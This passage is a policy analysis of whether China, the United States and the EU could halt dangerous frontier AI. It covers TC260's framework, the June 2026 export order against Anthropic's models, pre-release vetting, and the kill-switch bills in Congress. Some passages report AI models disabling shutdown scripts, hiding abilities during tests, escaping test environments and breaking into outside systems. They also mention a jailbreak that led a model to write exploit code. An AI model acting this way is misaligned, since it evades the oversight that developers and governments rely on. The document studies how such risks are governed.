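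Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the release of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. In the framework, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. The committee is concerned that people could become unable to predict or control AI's progress. It also lists behaviour that developers and testers have reported, including models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. Western researchers worry about largely the same warning signs.

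In the same document, though, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It asks for research into common principles for catastrophic risks and recommends regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies may try new products and make mistakes. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained that the framework is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. Companies might therefore follow it closely, but they do not have to stop training a model because it shows one of the listed behaviours.

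In May 2026, China issued guidelines for AI agents, which can use software and complete long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Guidelines cannot create new penalties under Chinese law, so officials would have to use an older law to punish a careless developer.

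A general AI law could fill these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in August 2023 and DigiChina made available in English, proposed a "negative list" of high-risk AI that developers would need a licence to build as well as to sell. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a short article on AI, with general commitments to development and safety supervision. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, so a vote is still some way off.

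### What the government is trying to protect

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an unusually detailed account of the government's fears about AI on 13 September 2026, in a magazine run by CAC. His ministry handles foreign espionage and domestic political security. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he said more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June and called for a comprehensive system to control the risks.

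Chen put political security first. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his fear that "hostile forces" will use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. According to Lee, one of Chen's examples was a convincing fake of a senior leader that sets off unrest. Chen also warned of cyberattacks, of foreign spies who use AI to gather data, and of countries that use their lead in AI to impose technology controls on others. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction.

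Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. He did not propose slower development. In Cowhig's translation of the essay (2026), innovation is the "primary driving force" and security is the "baseline requirement". Chen did not respond to the American companies that had just called for a slower pace, which China's foreign ministry dismissed as fearmongering.

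Lee concludes that Americans argue mainly about safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh political control against speed. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to confuse the two. A rule against politically sensitive output may require thorough testing without stopping a model from helping someone design a pathogen. Lee also observes that a Chinese developer has more to fear from a banned answer than from a distant catastrophe, because it could lose its business over the answer now.

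The pressure on officials to adopt AI quickly includes numerical targets. "AI+", a State Council programme to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life, sets targets for the use of AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can show their superiors their progress towards these targets, but the safety frameworks have no comparable measure. An ambitious official therefore has more to gain from installing agents than from delaying one that behaves oddly.

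Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve industry and services more than they want artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. A government with that aim might lose fairly little by giving up the most dangerous training runs, since factories can use cheaper models. But the country's leading laboratories are more ambitious. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

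China's leaders also appear to be paying more attention to loss of control. In July 2024 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, said this was the first time such a senior document had referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take the warning as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for slower development.

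### Could Beijing stop frontier training?

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a simple response to a rogue AI, in which Beijing would cut the power, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argues in The News International that central control over infrastructure and business may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster.

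There is a fairly strong case that China could enforce a planned halt to AI training. It has only a handful of leading developers, and their main offices and most of their staff are in the country. A large training run needs scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. The government could order the companies to stop, cut off the data centres and detain anyone who refused. In 2021 it shut much larger and more scattered industries for reasons that had far less to do with national survival.

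To halt dangerous training runs, Beijing would first have to know which ones were dangerous, and no binding rule makes laboratories report them. Some developers keep their own tests of dangerous abilities private. Chan notes that Chinese companies also use data centres abroad. Beijing could not cut the electricity there, though it could pressure the models' owners. A halt also would not recall open-weight models already released, such as Kimi.

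An emergency would be harder still to handle. Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026, so a Chinese model may not stay where its developers put it. Cutting the power works only if officials know where the system is running and act before it spreads. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that either the Chinese or the American government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident, according to The News International.

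Most of these objections concern a halt that is late or incomplete. A more basic problem is that Beijing has never ordered a halt to frontier AI, even a short one. It has stopped companies that challenged its regulators, burdened families or wasted electricity. To halt frontier AI, it would have to stop companies it counts on for growth, military strength and independence from American technology. No Chinese case from 2020 to 2022 involved a comparable sacrifice, since the government did not regard tutoring or Bitcoin as a source of national power.

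The illustrative figures gave a closed state a 0.9 probability of acting once its leaders knew of a danger, which is plausible as a measure of its ability to act. But if its leaders would want to halt a profitable AI system only three times in ten, the probability of action is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, slightly below the open state's 0.3. China's power to enforce a halt would then add little until its leaders became more willing to order one.

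Chinese leaders may become more willing to act on AI risk, as they did on climate change. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that they came to see climate change as a serious threat in the late 2000s, and that energy security alone cannot explain their efforts since then to cut emissions. Chan thinks AI safety will likewise have to become a domestic priority before Beijing acts on it, because Chinese officials will resist anything that looks like a foreign demand.

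## How democratic executives and regulators have halted dangerous technology

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two AI models it had released that Tuesday. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models for all users worldwide. Congress did not vote on the order, and no judge approved it in advance. A government with many veto players can therefore move at least as fast as China's did against Ant Group, if its legislature has already given someone the power to act.

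V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, so the episode is imperfect evidence about liberal democracies. The older American cases below come from years when the country was one.

### Power granted in advance

Because legislators cannot foresee every danger or vote on each one in time, they can pass a law that lets an official or agency act once certain conditions hold. Courts and legislators can review the decision afterwards. The usual veto players must all agree to the law, but a single authority decides whether to act when a danger arises. A single decision-maker acts on more false alarms, which courts and legislators then have to catch in their review.

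Some legislatures build that review into the power. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can issue emergency regulations to prevent serious harm to human welfare. The regulations lapse within about a week of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. This is close to the short, renewable pause that would limit the harm from false alarms.

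Review is weaker in the United States. Congress can end a national emergency only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Once a president has used a delegated power to impose a restriction, the vetoes that normally slow new restrictions make it harder to remove.

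The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power over exports. The department can send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Act also exempts most export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

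### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic warned in the spring that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking, and kept it from the public. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

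Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report within days of the release.

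Accounts conflict about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

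On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans from the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked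 a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers had been meeting officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Fable became publicly available again the next day, but Mythos was still available only to organizations the government had approved.

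### The legal basis and the reasons

The government did not announce its reasons, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Lutnick cited a risk in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had apparently never used that section before.

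Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons too, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

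The best counterargument is that access could transfer some of the technology even if the model never leaves its owner's servers, through "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, showing a program's source code, its readable form, to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. The same rule does not cover the finished program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source.

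The decision also received little scrutiny inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

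Before Lutnick lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that there had been "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. However, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concern, and Lutnick kept the right to change the terms. Other developers could not have learned from this what standard their own models had to meet.

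The order may have been a false alarm. Anthropic reported that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If so, the order kept very little from attackers while depriving defenders of a useful tool. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the government's evidence. Even a needless 18-day suspension is worth accepting if the same power would stop a model that really could cause a catastrophe. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks milder remedies. For example, it might have given Anthropic a few days to repair the filter.

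Courts can force officials to justify their actions, but they need time. In a separate dispute, the administration declared Anthropic a security risk to military supply chains in February and March and barred federal agencies from using its products. At the end of August, a judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI, according to Fortune (2026). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the record offered to justify the government's actions as "slim". That final ruling came about six months after the first designation, whereas the export order lasted less than three weeks.

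### Voluntary vetting

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that promised much less intervention. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had refused to sign a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under another clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of either development or release.

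The release of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the vetting was not fully voluntary. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave it only to about 20 partners. CAISI examined the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it. When OpenAI announced the preview, it said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

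The government obtained this delay without issuing an order. An order was probably unnecessary after the Anthropic case, since Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the scheme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The administration completed the scheme's details in August but had still not published them in mid-October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so critics could not tell which models the scheme covered.

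Informal pressure is quick and needs no new law, but it works best on companies that want the government's goodwill. A developer that believed the export order was illegal could refuse the next request and go to court.

### Earlier pauses in biology

Scientists, not officials, began the best-known American pause in research. In 1973 researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. Almost all researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

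The NIH guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment and required stronger containment for riskier ones. They bound only federally funded researchers, although companies generally followed them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted faster and imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976. NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s, as experience accumulated without any sign of the feared diseases. The restrictions had probably been stricter than necessary, and the government corrected them without a scandal or a change of leaders.

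The second pause concerned "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax and influenza, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them resume. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when new case-by-case reviews replaced it.

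The White House needed no new law for the funding pause, because agencies already had discretion over their grants. But the pause did not bind privately funded laboratories, and NIH, which paid for much of the research, also decided which projects the pause covered. A similar pause would have even less effect on frontier AI, whose developers raise most of their money from investors and customers. The Berg committee's voluntary moratorium would also be hard to repeat. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 risked losing scientific priority for a few months, whereas an AI company that stops alone may lose its market.

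### Grounding an aircraft

Aviation has a permanent safety agency with clear powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane may carry passengers, and it can ground every aircraft of that design by emergency order if it later finds a defect. Airlines and manufacturers can challenge the order in court, but the aircraft normally stay grounded in the meantime.

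The FAA has sometimes used this power promptly, but it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX too late. After one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis suggested that the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The agency warned pilots about the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the type on 11 March, the European Union's regulator on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA had the authority and the information to act months earlier, so veto players did not cause the delay.

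In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It let them fly again less than three weeks later, once it had approved an inspection procedure. Unlike the Commerce Department in June 2026, the FAA published its order, named the defect and told airlines what they had to do to return the planes to service.

Both groundings followed visible accidents, but a government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may have no such accident to respond to. The FAA also draws on decades of crash investigations and has inspectors who know what makes an aircraft safe. CAISI can test models, but there is no comparable agreement on what makes a model safe.

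### Release, internal use and training

Stopping a release keeps a model from outside users who might misuse it. It does not prevent theft of the model, a company's internal use of it to write code and run experiments, or loss of control during training or testing. To address those dangers, a government would need to regulate what happens inside the laboratory.

| Power | Public release | Internal use | Training |
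|---|---|---|---|
| US export order of June 2026 | Stopped it in practice | Foreign staff only | Indirectly, through foreign staff |
| US voluntary vetting | Delay by agreement | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Can order withdrawal from the EU market | Very little | No general power to halt it |

The June order restricted some work inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees. Their American colleagues could legally keep using and improving the models. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading, companies might need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems, which could seriously slow a laboratory that depends on them. Restricting foreign staff would also be a poor way to make training safer because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could exclude some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

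The European Commission has more explicit power over releases. Since August 2026 it has been able to order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models that break the AI Act. But the Act mostly exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the leading laboratories are outside Europe.

American law offers no obvious way to halt a training run at home. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large runs, but the order gave officials no power to stop one, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with Lawfare why the executive lacks clear authority even to require vetting before release. A president could still try to halt training in an emergency and defend the decision later. Harry Truman did something similar in April 1952, when he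 seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power.

Two months might be long enough to deal with a dangerous model, so an illegal order could still help if the company obeyed it. A lasting halt would need a statute. Congress could forbid training runs above a certain size without a licence, much as airlines cannot fly aircraft types that the FAA has not certified. The most relevant bill, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, would instead require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, as the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes.

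## Legislative deadlock and industry influence in democracies

By the end of November 2026, members of both parties had introduced bills in Congress that would let officials shut down a dangerous AI system, but Congress had passed none of them. American legislators have to get a bill past many possible vetoes, and they hear far more from AI companies than from the people a disaster would harm. Voters rarely reward legislators for prevention, and many legislators fear that restraint would help China.

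### Why legislatures put off prevention

In practice, bills in Congress can be blocked at more points than the Constitution requires. The Speaker of the House can refuse to schedule a vote, a committee chair can let a bill lapse, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

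Vetoes can't be the whole explanation, because Britain has far fewer and also delayed legislation. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. It won a large majority but then governed for more than a year without introducing a bill. South Korea's parliament, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in December 2024, during a constitutional crisis.

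Lobbying is another likely cause. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company would spend millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up a weekend to defend $30. Such lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which officials write the rules to suit the industry.

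Divided government makes laws easier to block, because a lobbyist can target whichever body with a veto is easiest to persuade. With four such bodies, the illustrative chance of passing a justified restriction was about 24%. A company that halved one body's chance of approving it would cut the overall chance to about 12%. To pass a law of its own, the company would have to win over all four. Under a single ruler, lobbyists can't choose which body to target, but a company that wins over the ruler needs no one else's approval.

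Elections also discourage prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared votes in US presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

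The incentive may be weaker still for AI. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year would have a 45% chance of happening within 30 years but only about an 8% chance within one presidential term. If a president restricted AI, voters at the next election would therefore very probably have felt the downsides of the restriction without seeing a disaster that justified it.

Voters say they want prevention. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% supported requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. But agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, and legislators seem to respond faster to harms that voters already feel. In the same week of September that Senate leaders said they had no AI safety bill ready for a vote, the House passed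 a bill on how data centres affect electricity costs.

Competition with China is another argument against regulation. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". That is a reasonable objection to a long halt by the United States alone, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind. But it doesn't justify opposing the publication of safety plans or the reporting of accidents, which would hardly slow anyone down. Chinese leaders can also refuse to slow down for fear of losing ground, so the problem is not specific to democracies.

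### State laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that a law based on size and cost would not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security.

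A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which demands much less. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law gives some protection to employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown mechanism, and developers still decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

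New York weakened its law in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Lobbying probably explains some of this. But a governor who worries about jobs and tax revenue could reach the same position without being lobbied, and the narrower bills did become law. Not all the later bills have been weaker, either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to add a requirement for independent audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies.

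In Utah the obstacle was the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. The result doesn't prove that voters cared about the AI bill, but it does show that the White House's opposition didn't end Fiefia's career.

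### The fight over preemption

Companies that sell the same model everywhere do not want to follow fifty sets of state rules, so they would prefer preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a revised version of the ban. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that Congress also kept preemption out of the annual defence bill in December, despite pressure from the administration.

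President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he told the attorney general to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal grants from states with such laws. As of mid-June, ABC News had found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money. States had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before.

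The next attempt combined preemption with federal safety rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups immediately opposed the draft, complaining that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it.

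### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
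| Which models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
| Which activities | Development, internal use and release | Systems offered to others |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| House committee | Energy and Commerce | Homeland Security |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report on its abilities and risks. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that spend at least $10 billion would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible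 Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, even though they have a strong interest in finding that the benefits outweigh the risk.

The bill's emergency power would fix several faults of the June order against Anthropic. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic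 risk. But an official might get around that limit by giving a different reason, such as the danger of foreign military use.

Preemption is the most disputed part of the bill. It would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that preemption would take effect at once and never expire, while the new market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop. Large developers would also have a year to publish their first federal safety framework, so for some months neither the states nor the federal government might require one. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but had not yet published a revised bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

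The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Lieu argues that the government had to use a trade law against Anthropic because it had nothing better, and that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure".

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to OpenAI's July incident, in which AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As written, the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that it excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. This is a serious gap if Congress wants to prevent loss of control, because a laboratory is likely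 to first encounter a dangerous new ability in its own tests.

### Congress and the September warnings

In September 2026 AI companies warned publicly that their most advanced models threatened national security, and some called for a slower pace. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had united behind a plan, and that Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their weekly policy lunch. This deadlock persisted even though part of the industry was asking for restraint, which ought to make regulation easier to pass. Johnson said companies could slow down voluntarily, ignoring the competition between them. Trump called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

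Several senators were working on bills. Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, had one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure it would get any traction. Another bipartisan pair, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the federal government block releases and would preempt state laws.

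Preempting state AI laws is a natural bargain between members of Congress who want federal safety rules and those who want fewer state rules, but it gives each side a reason to vote no. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles AI, opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while many Republicans would reject the strong standard that might persuade her. In the veto-player model, both sides may prefer current law to any compromise the other would accept. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but saw no quick route to a law.

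### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have funded two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The other, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

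AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Much of it went to one Democratic primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

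The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

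The industry may have gained influence in Congress even though some of the candidates it backed lost. Republicans did badly in general in November, so some of these candidates would have lost even without AI money. Most of Leading the Future's spending in the general election went to safe seats, where it could not change who won but might make the winner more willing to listen to the industry. The Bores race could also deter other legislators from sponsoring safety bills, because a sponsor may now face an $8 million opposition campaign, even if the same bill might attract $15 million in support.

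Public First also suggests that the industry is not united against the public. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger safeguards, but a large company can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act limit that advantage by applying the most expensive duties only to the biggest spenders.

There is even less evidence that voters corrected AI policy. People may vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any view about engineered pathogens. Democrats won the House and will control its agenda from January 2027, and they have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there, but Trump could veto a safety bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the variety of state laws. The elections mostly showed that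 money from the AI industry is a poor way to win contested seats. Opponents of regulation can still succeed without winning any of those seats, because Congress has to act for federal restrictions to become law.

### Delay in the European Union

The European Union has many vetoes too. A law normally needs a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing 65% of the population. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it. One advantage of the slow pace was that legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they could add specific rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft lacked.

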